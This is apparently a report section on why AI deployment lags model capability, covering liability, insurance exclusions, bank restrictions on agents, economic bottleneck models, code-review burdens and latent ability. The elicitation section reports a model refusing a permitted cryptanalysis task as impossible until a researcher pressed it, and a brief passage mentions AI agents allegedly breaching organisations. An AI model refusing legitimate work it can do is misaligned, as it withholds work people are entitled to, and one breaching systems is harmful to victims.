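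Professional rules prevent full automation by requiring a named person to answer for the work. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its claims rest on a reasonable inquiry, regardless of who or what drafted it. A model can write the whole document in a minute, but the lawyer still has to check it or risk a penalty. Doctors have similar reasons for caution, including malpractice suits and professional codes, and radiology also has its own licensing rules. Such rules legally limit AI to assisting professionals, even when its draft needs no changes.

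EU member states had to write Directive 2024/2853 into national law by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. ActuIA notes that this liability covers harm to people but not lost money, so it would not help a business whose agent had paid the wrong supplier.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI liability directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. In October 2026 the Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament wanted to bring it back, while Arba Kokalari, a leading centre-right member, argued that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules (The Next Web, *EU lawmakers split over bringing back AI liability rules*, 2026).

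Stricter liability does not always slow adoption. A firm that knows which errors it must pay for can estimate their cost and set money aside, but one that doesn't know who will have to pay may prefer to do nothing. Rob Hornby, global co-chief executive of the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies worried about being liable further down the chain were "just stopping the activity".

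### One bad error in 5,000

Rare mistakes can cost a firm more than it saves on all the rest of its cases. Suppose a customs broker files 10,000 import declarations a year, and an AI agent saves $20 on each, or $200,000 in total. In one declaration out of 5,000, the agent enters a wrong code that nobody notices until the authorities demand $150,000 in duties and fines. The broker can expect two such errors a year, costing $300,000, so the agent loses the firm $100,000 a year even though 99.98% of its declarations are correct.

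A trial probably wouldn't reveal the problem. If the broker tested the agent on 1,000 declarations, it would probably save $20,000, and the chance of seeing no serious error would be 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%.

People make mistakes too, so the agent's error rate should be compared with the staff's. If employees enter a similarly expensive wrong code once in 10,000 declarations, the agent adds only one error a year. That extra error costs $150,000, and the broker comes out $50,000 ahead by using the agent. A manager who counts only the agent's errors would wrongly reject it.

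Human review may be better still. If a reviewer costs $5 per declaration and catches 90% of the agent's serious errors, the broker pays $50,000 for reviews and can expect to lose another $30,000 to the errors that remain. That leaves $120,000 of the $200,000 saved, before counting the losses that the staff's own errors used to cause. A firm therefore has good reason to keep a person involved even when the agent is almost always right.

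### Why insurers withdrew some cover

Firms normally insure themselves against rare, large losses. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many losses from AI because they didn't mention it, which lawyers call "silent AI". Insurers became uneasy because one AI fault can lead to many claims at once, and they have little history from which to set a price (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). If a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line passes a whole defective run, the manufacturer can face thousands of identical claims. A fault in a widely used model could hit many customers at the same time, but insurance works best when losses are independent, so that many customers' premiums pay for a few customers' losses.

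Most American general liability insurers base their policies on Verisk's standard forms. In January 2026 Verisk introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, the broadest of which removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" it, including injury to someone's reputation or privacy through advertising. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, though nobody would know how many had applied them until customers renewed their policies. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November the exclusions were spreading to professional liability policies too, and that most customers hadn't checked whether they were still covered.

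John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If an employee uses a chatbot to polish one paragraph of a safety manual and a customer is later hurt, the insurer and the firm could spend years arguing over whether the injury arose out of AI.

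This obstacle may not last. About 20 years ago, insurers found that their policies covered computer break-ins they had never priced. They excluded break-ins from those policies, then sold separate cyber policies. Lyons sees the same pattern repeating faster with AI. Some British insurers have begun to state that their policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

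### When caution was right

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, offered a tool that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, and many American hospitals switched it on.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the tool on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the results in 2021. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It raised alerts during 18% of all stays, but only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff who responded to every alert would have spent most of that effort on patients without it.

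One cause, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, is that the developers trained the model on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records, a prescription is an excellent sign of sepsis because doctors use antibiotics to treat it. But a warning that depends on the doctor having noticed the problem comes too late to be useful.

A hospital would have been right to insist on testing the tool with its own patients before relying on it, even if that seemed slow. The tool was an older kind of predictive model, not a language model, so its error rates don't apply to the agents of 2026. The reason for local testing still applies, because a developer's tests may contain information that will be missing in use. Caution can also do harm, since patients lose out if a hospital spends two years testing a tool that works. A few months of checking against past records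 is much easier to defend.

### The case for a faster change

Many people in the industry think the comparison with electricity is misleading. Electrification required power stations, wires and new buildings, whereas anyone with an internet connection can use a new model the day it is released. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years.

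Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison ignores how much people use the technology and how much more a computer cost. Those 40% of adults used generative AI for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Professional use can also look more radical than it is. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and about 12% in 2024. Firms' low spending on AI per employee in later years supports the same reply. But quick access removes one source of delay, and a person who already has a chatbot can start using a better model without buying anything.

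New firms might avoid having to reorganise. A company founded in 2026 has no old accounts system and can design its procedures around agents from the start. The history of electrification partly supports this, because industries that were growing fast and building new plants adopted the new factory layout early. But a new insurer or law firm still needs a licence, customers and liability insurance, and it takes time to win business from established rivals. AI companies are the closest thing to a test of this idea. By late 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code, so part of one occupation had changed within a few years rather than decades, though software is unusually well suited to AI.

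Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Chatbots are awkward to integrate because firms must build procedures around them. He expected them to give way to an agent that works like a remote employee, with its own account and the ability to use ordinary software, read messages and join calls. A firm would take it on much as it takes on a new hire, which most firms already know how to do. He therefore thought it plausible that companies would still be struggling to integrate weaker models when this agent arrived, and that AI's economic value would then jump.

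On this view, slow adoption until 2026 isn't evidence of slow adoption afterwards, because the agents weren't good enough for a fair test. Even in November 2026, none of them met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task.

Banks are restricting AI agents that try to log in as a person does. In October 2026 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced that the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. When the bank detects an agent using a customer's password, it refuses access (Joshua Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, Fortune). Citigroup also bars agents from logging in. Bank of America is limiting agents until it settles who is liable for payments that an AI authorises (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

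The banks have real security concerns. In one criminal campaign, three AI agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. The banks also have a commercial motive. Albu notes that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would cost the banks money.

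These bans apply to outside agents. A bank can still give an agent an account to do the bank's own paperwork, so the bans don't refute Aschenbrenner's claim about employers. But they may prevent a firm's agent from finishing work that requires another company's systems, however well the agent uses a computer.

Partial access has come sooner than full access. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its platform. The assistants could analyse investments and place trades that the customer approved, but they couldn't make payments or withdraw money. Meta and the software company Sierra are developing a standard way for an agent to identify itself and prove that it has the customer's permission.

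An agent that behaves like a remote employee would remove much of the cost of old software and some of the cost of retraining, but it wouldn't settle who is liable for its mistakes. Unlike an agent, an employee can lose a job or a professional licence, and an employer's ordinary insurance may cover the employee's mistakes but exclude the agent's.

Integration costs could fall within a few years, first at new companies and in software, if agents learn to use firms' existing systems. Liability will probably hold back automation for longer in medicine, law and finance, because even if better models make fewer errors, someone still has to determine who pays for those that remain.

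## How much does the remaining human work limit the gain?

Even where agents work well and someone accepts liability for them, people still do part of the work, and the job isn't done until they finish. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a similar limit for machines that could speed up only part of a program. Economists have since developed related ideas about firms and whole economies, and several expect the remaining human work to hold back AI's effects for decades.

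### Amdahl's law

Let s be the share of working time that AI speeds up, and k the number of times faster that share becomes. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − s and the rest now takes s/k. The job as a whole therefore becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Suppose a consultant spends ten hours on a report, six on research and drafting and four on talking to the client, checking the figures and deciding what to recommend. An AI that does the research and drafting ten times as fast cuts those six hours to 36 minutes, so the report takes 4 hours 36 minutes. With s = 0.6 and k = 10, the formula gives a speedup of 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. An infinitely fast AI would save only another 36 minutes, which limits the speedup to 1/0.4, or 2.5. Running several agents at once doesn't raise this limit, because each report still needs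 four hours of the consultant's time.

The blogger Philipp Dubach estimates that writing code is 25–35% of the work of developing software. On that estimate, even instant coding would make the whole process only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. A company can therefore have AI write over 90% of its code, as Anthropic did in September 2026, and still develop software much less than ten times as fast as before.

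Amdahl's law assumes that the human part takes as long as before, which may be too optimistic. If the consultant needs an extra hour to check the AI's draft, the report takes 5 hours 36 minutes and the gain falls to 1.8-fold.

### Baumol's quartet and Kremer's O-ring

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why costs rise in industries that can't become more productive, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has risen because musicians could otherwise leave for better-paid work. Concerts have therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. As the products of fast-improving industries get cheaper, a growing share of the economy's workers and spending goes to industries that improve slowly.

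Suppose a country has 100 workers, half making furniture and half caring for the elderly, and always wants the two in equal proportions. If furniture makers become ten times as productive, the country needs only nine of them, and the other 91 workers can provide care. Output of both rises by 82%, the same gain Amdahl's formula gives for s = 0.5 and k = 10. Another tenfold improvement in furniture making would add only 9%, because few furniture makers are left to move into care.

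Farming went through this shift. It employed 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% today, as the economist Luis Garicano notes in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*.

While Baumol's theory is about the quantity of slow work, Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory is about its quality. It is named after the type of rubber seal whose failure led the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. In Kremer's model, a product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so one badly done task reduces the value of all the others.

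Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. Suppose a manager has 12 hours a week for scheduling, reports and negotiations, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Four hours on each gives a value of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If an AI takes over the scheduling but does it only as well as the manager could in two hours, the manager can spend six hours on each of the other tasks, and the value rises to 2 × 6 × 6 = 72. Handing over the reports as well, at the same quality, would reduce the value to 2 × 2 × 12 = 48.

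Automating one of the manager's tasks has made the manager harder to replace at the others. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of exposure to AI, which add up tasks one by one, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way, and that wages can even rise. They also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, so adoption can come in jumps even when the AI improves smoothly.

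Even if part of a job still needs people, that doesn't guarantee that everyone keeps a job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. If AI did 90% of a lawyer's work, then by Amdahl's law each lawyer could handle up to ten times as many cases. But if clients brought only twice as many, a law firm could need as few as a fifth of its lawyers.

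### The weak-links model

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, extend this reasoning to the whole economy. They treat output as the result of many tasks, all of them essential. In its simplest form, their model is

Y = (Y₁^r + Y₂^r + … + Yₙ^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is total output and Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task. The main parameter, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, r is negative. A task that becomes infinitely plentiful then adds zero to the sum in brackets, and the scarcer tasks, or weak links, determine total output.

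If two tasks each have an output of 2 and σ = 0.5, then r = −1 and total output is 1 / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1. If AI raises the first task's output tenfold to 20, total output rises to 1 / (1/20 + 1/2), or about 1.82. As the first task's output grows without limit, total output approaches 2.

If AI does tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and can do unlimited amounts of them, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.5 this is Amdahl's limit, 1/(1 − s). Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, which makes the gains smaller.

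| What AI does without limit | Share of costs (s) | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the tasks software does now | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work, taken as half of labour | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All but a twentieth of the economy's tasks | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The choice of σ matters a lot, especially in the last row. Jones and Tonetti base their value on studies of how easily machines can replace labour, which mostly find values below 1, and on what firms pay for computing. Since about 2000, the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If firms could easily have used cheap computing in place of other inputs, that share should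 have risen.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones making the point more simply. Office workers have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times as productive.

The middle row probably understates the gain, because the calculation leaves the amount of other work unchanged. If AI did all cognitive work, many of the people now doing it would move to the remaining tasks, as the furniture makers moved into care, and output would rise further.

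### Work that doesn't come apart

These models assume that a firm can hand tasks to a machine one at a time. Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in *Messy Jobs* (2026) that this is often impossible because most jobs "are bundles of tasks that must be performed together" (quoted in Chicago Booth Review). In the formal version of their argument, *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026), the effect of AI depends on both whether AI can do a task and how much it costs to separate that task from its job.

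The tasks in a job are only weakly bundled when they are easy to separate. Travel agents used to search for flights and issue tickets, and customers found it easy to do both online. Employment at American travel agencies is now more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. The agents who remained moved into planning complicated trips, and their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

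Accountants' tasks are harder to separate from one another. Accountants apply tax law to a particular client, sign audits that banks rely on, and carry the legal risk. In a 2013 study, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94% probability that computers would automate the occupation. The United States still has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and its Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 5% more by 2034. It expects employment of bookkeeping clerks, whose work is easier to separate, to fall by 6%.

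Tasks are hard to separate when nobody can predict which ones a customer will need. A Chinese customer-service firm had used a specialised AI model for two years but still depended on human agents to notice what callers weren't saying and to keep complaints off social media. A routine call could turn delicate halfway through, and a manager there thought constant switching between AI and people would cost too much. Separating tasks is also inefficient when a worker learns something from one task that helps with the next, as when a lawyer reads a contract differently after meeting the client. And if an AI and a person produce something together, it can be hard to tell whose mistake ruined it.

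Some work requires the authority to make a decision, rather than information. On a building site, an electrician and a plumber may need the same wall on the same day, and no contract sets the order. Somebody has to decide who goes first and bear the consequences. Silicon Continent explains meetings in the same way. People more readily accept a decision they dislike if they have had a fair hearing and can hold someone responsible for the result. If that is why firms hold meetings, an AI that writes perfect summaries won't shorten them much.

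The argument about authority is stronger than the one about switching costs. A firm has to switch between AI and people only while the AI can't handle the delicate part of a call. Once it can, the firm can give it the whole call, and the strong bundle no longer protects anyone's job. Explaining afterward why a bundle held together is also easier than predicting that it will. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) reports Garicano's own view that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking.

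### When checking sets the pace

Frey, whose 2013 study was pessimistic about accountants, now expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) attributes this to a new bottleneck, the need to check AI output. Spreadsheets and search engines made calculation and searching faster, and spreadsheets do arithmetic reliably. Generative AI produces whole documents and programs that can look right but be wrong. Anyone accountable for the result has to check it, which requires much of the expertise that the AI was supposed to replace.

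Frey calls the burden of this checking the verification tax. In a large study of customer support, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, which Frey attributes partly to standardised tasks whose results were easy to evaluate. Mistakes are less acceptable in legal work. In April 2026 the prominent New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to explain a bankruptcy filing that contained invented citations. Its own reviewers had missed them, and the opposing lawyers found them.

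Frey also warns that firms that let AI write first drafts may hire and train fewer junior staff. In the longer run, those firms would then have fewer experts able to check the AI's work.

The theory fits some work better than other work. A computer checked the Riemann proof, so mathematicians did not have to read it to know it was correct. Most office work has no automatic checker like Lean. Programming is somewhere in between, because automated tests catch some faults and reviewers have to find the rest. Programming also has the best records of what happens when AI makes production easier.

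According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub in June 2026. Another programmer normally reads a pull request before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company through this change. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21 a month to 44. Because more developers were also contributing, total pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had to handle twice as many.

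The company kept up by reviewing less thoroughly. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Despite this, the share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise.

The company let most of the extra code through with less human attention and no obvious rise in failures. This is evidence against a fixed bottleneck, since Frey's argument implies that reviewers should have held output back. He and colleagues warn that reversals are a coarse measure that misses hidden defects and hard-to-maintain code. The company also gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so few other companies are likely to gain as much.

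The results look worse in Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers. Tasks involving code rose by 210%, but completed tasks of all kinds rose by only 34%, roughly the pattern Amdahl's law predicts. Median review time increased fivefold, 31% more pull requests went through without any review, and bugs per developer rose by 54%. Faros sells software for measuring developers' work, so it has a commercial interest in showing that firms need such measurements. Its comparison between periods of low and high AI use also can't rule out other causes.

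Review did not slow AI-written code everywhere. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that in public GitHub projects, agents' pull requests were accepted faster than people's in every month studied. They were also more likely to get no review, which may partly explain the difference.

### Can AI do the checking too?

If human review limits the gain, firms could use AI to speed it up. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Developers reported that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not find it any easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests. AI removed many small faults, and 71% of respondents agreed that they now spent more of their reviewing on larger matters such as design and purpose,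 which take longer to check than spelling or formatting. More than half also put more effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem.

The typical respondent spent 6–10 hours a week on review. If everything else in a 40-hour week became instant but each change still needed as much review, developers could spend the whole week reviewing, and output could rise four- to nearly sevenfold. That limit is well above the doubling at the company He and colleagues studied. But when AI lets developers submit changes they understand less well, each change needs more review, and the limit falls.

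Easier checking can also attract more work to check. GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025, and *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared how open-source projects changed afterwards. Projects that adopted it dealt with human contributions faster, but they also received many more submissions, so their maintainers had more to do. Over time, human submissions fell, while submissions from automated accounts stayed high and took longer to accept. Most of these accounts were simple programs following fixed rules, so the result may not hold for AI agents.

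Newman and colleagues found that developers rated other remedies as most useful, such as giving people time for review and making authors check their work before submitting it. Both ease the bottleneck but keep a person in the process. Some companies have gone further, such as the software company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that humans must not review the code.

### What happens as the human share disappears

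StrongDM's approach suggests the best reply to the whole argument, which is that AI may also learn to review, decide and deal with clients. If it does, Amdahl's formula predicts small gains for a long time, followed by very large ones.

Suppose AI takes over another tenth of the original work each year and does it instantly, so only the human share takes time.

| Year | Share AI does (s) | Speed compared with the start |
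|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 3 | 30% | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 50% | 2 times |
| 7 | 70% | 3.3 times |
| 8 | 80% | 5 times |
| 9 | 90% | 10 times |
| 9.9 | 99% | 100 times |

The same amount of automation adds 11% in the first year and doubles the total in the ninth. Someone who measured the gain in year three could easily have concluded that AI didn't matter much. When s reaches 1, human work no longer limits the gain, and the formula reduces to k, the speed of the AI.

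A working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, *Workflows and Automation*, gives another reason to expect the gains to come late. Workers often get better at one task by doing a related one. They may keep doing some tasks that a machine could take over, because the practice helps them with the tasks the machine can't do. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little, and automating the rest adds much more.

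The last tenth of the work may take more than a year to automate, because it may be the hardest part and people may refuse to give up some of it. Amdahl's formula doesn't predict how long it will take, so Jones and Tonetti simulate several futures. If machines keep improving relative to people as fast as they have across American business since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It then explodes before 2060, but only if every essential task can eventually be automated. If people must always do even 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which the simulations set at 0.5% a year.

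In the slower scenario, these outcomes look almost identical for the next 75 years, so we can't tell from weak growth in 2026 whether some human work will always remain.

The simulations also depend on some fragile measurements. To estimate how quickly machines took over tasks in past decades, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. If the true rate was half ChatGPT's figure, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

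Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but disagree about how soon AI will remove them. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to assume, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of their disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks growth won't speed up until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

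This part of the gap could therefore stay wide and then close quickly. In software, it might close within a few years, since one company already had AI reviewing most of its code changes by April 2026. It could last for decades where the remaining work is exercising authority or caring for people.

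## How much ability did users fail to draw out?

Even after an employer has settled every question of liability, integration and review, a capable model can do poor work because staff give it bad instructions or the wrong tools. Researchers call it elicitation when someone gets a model to show the ability it has, through prompts, scaffolds, tools or further training. Ability that users have not yet elicited is latent. Some of the largest AI companies argued in 2026 that models had a lot of latent ability. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reports that OpenAI's product head, Fidji Simo, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both saw users rather than models as the bottleneck.

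### Four ways to miss an ability

A museum that wants a model to catalogue 5,000 old photographs could get useless results for any of four reasons.

| What is missing | What goes wrong | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| A good prompt | The curator types "describe this photo" and doesn't mention the catalogue's format | The curator, in minutes |
| A good scaffold | The model starts afresh with each photo, so one street gets three different names | A programmer, in days |
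| Tools | The model can't search old maps or enlarge a shop sign | The museum's IT staff |
| Further training | The model recognises cars and uniforms but doesn't use them to date a photo until it has trained on dated examples | Usually the model's developer |

Further training is the hardest case to classify, because enough of it could teach a model almost anything. If a little training improves performance a lot, the model probably had most of the ability already.

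### Cheap improvements before 2024

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared the gains from many such improvements. They used only published results, which they converted into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more compute the original training would have needed to raise the score by the same amount. For example, Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the tools were therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

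| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Training it to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| A scaffold that lets it plan and learn from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
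| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training it to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training would have. The InstructGPT result is the clearest sign of latent ability. A tiny amount of extra training made the model much better at doing what people asked but did not improve its scores on many other language tests, which suggests that the training mainly made existing knowledge easier to use.

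Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure, and most of the gains applied only to particular kinds of task. The figures also can't show how much ability remained untapped in 2026. For instance, developers now train models to reason before they answer, so users no longer have to ask them to.

### Prompts and experience

A user's persistence alone can change what a model achieves. In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview, one on the HAWK signature scheme and a new one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model at first refused to try, on the grounds that the existing attacks on AES could not be improved. Willison (2026) reproduces the researcher's prompts. In one, the researcher complained that "the models tend to think it is impossible to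 solve so they don't try". In most of the others, the researcher told the model to stop choosing easy targets and find something worth publishing.

Anyone who accepted the first refusal would have concluded that the model lacked the ability. But the researcher knew enough cryptography to tell which results would be new. A user without that knowledge might have pushed the model towards a worthless answer.

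Ordinary users seem to gain much less from experience. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced group's conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed. Some of this gap came from their choice of tasks, since it was only about three points between people doing the same narrowly defined task. It was about four points after further adjustments for the model, purpose and country.

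Even four points may overstate what people learned. Early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got nothing useful from Claude had probably stopped using it before six months. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded. If the whole difference came from learning, it would still be small compared with the gap between contest results and automation.

The experienced users were also more likely to work back and forth with Claude and less likely to hand over a whole task. Practice may therefore make people better at working with AI without leading them to hand over more tasks.

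### The capability overhang

OpenAI calls unused AI ability a capability overhang. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) defines this as the gap between typical use and what AI tools can do. *AI for self empowerment* (2026), also from OpenAI, defines it more broadly, as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. Under the broader definition, an agent that a hospital's lawyers won't allow is part of the overhang, even if the staff know how to use it.

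OpenAI estimated the overhang by counting the reasoning tokens its models used for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much. Many active users of ChatGPT Enterprise had never tried its more advanced features: 19% had never used data analysis, 14% reasoning and 12% search.

These numbers show that people use AI very differently, but not that the median user is missing much. The heaviest users used nearly three times as much reasoning per message, so much of the sevenfold difference comes from sending more messages. A programmer with a hard bug needs more reasoning than a receptionist who wants a polite email, and the receptionist may have no data to analyse. OpenAI concedes that its measure is an imperfect proxy. It also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those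 who used advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits AI would both use more features and save more time.

OpenAI earns more when customers use its products more, and heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that the company's warning about this gap is also advertising. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks "clear product-market fit", meaning a product that many people want. If most users find little to do with a tool, the problem may be the tool rather than the users.

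### How much a better scaffold adds

Controlled tests of scaffolds give mixed results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on a benchmark of general office-assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the best scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 beat the worst by 28 percentage points when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the effect. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds, but Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on the harder tasks.

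METR (2026) found no such gain in software tasks. It measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in the commercial scaffolds Claude Code and Codex, and neither model did significantly better than in METR's own, simpler scaffolds. METR notes that companies design the commercial scaffolds for people who check in on the agent's work, whereas in its tests the agent works alone. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also reports small differences in success between scaffolds, at most eight points for a given model. But the tokens used per solved task varied by up to 40 times, so a poor scaffold can make a capable agent too expensive to use.

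The results are compatible if a bad scaffold greatly reduces performance but an elaborate one performs only slightly better than a decent one. An earlier result cited by Starace fits this reading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with little effort at elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

### Old ciphers and new attention

In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of historical ciphers, some centuries old. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. This took six hours, and Church needed to know "very little" about codebreaking. The letter had remained undeciphered in an online archive because historians had more important things to do than spend weeks on it. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of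 unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

Another user simply asked Astra to see whether it could break any of the unsolved wartime messages on a website about the German Enigma machine. Schneier (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* that the model chose a promising message from 1941, guessed that it contained a repeated place name, wrote its own Enigma simulator and found the key.

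People had tried to get AI to solve ciphers before, so these cases may not show latent ability that only needed someone to try. Geby Jaff of the AI testing company Vals AI had spent months asking leading models to solve an important cipher, and reports in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (2026) that none produced a verified solution until Claude Fable 5.1. (A commenter on Schneier's blog linked to a refutation of that solution, but the earlier failures count as evidence either way.) In February, Tomokiyo's blog, Cryptiana (2026), noted that AI had failed at a simple puzzle from a television series, which required breaking a long number into its prime factors and reading the exponents 5, 14, 9, 7, 13 and 1 as letters to spell "ENIGMA". Specialists had also tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on encrypted postcards, in *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*.

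The historian Benjamin Breen thinks the models themselves made the difference. Breen (2026), *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, argues that historians working with the newest models could now make numerous advances, which was not true a year earlier. Breen also points to new evidence in the Enigma case, where Astra seems to have found a note, posted that July, about related messages that had just turned up in a German archive. An older model given the same task in 2025 would not have had that clue.

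New models, new attention and sometimes new documents therefore all contributed. A better test would be to give a model from 2025 the same ciphers and documents, with the same time and tools as Astra had. If it succeeded, that would show that the 2025 model already had the ability.

Even then, ciphers would be a poor guide to most paid work. An amateur can usually tell when the model has solved a cipher, because the gibberish becomes readable sentences, but has no such way to check a job like redesigning a client's bathroom.

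### The Remote Labor Index as a test case

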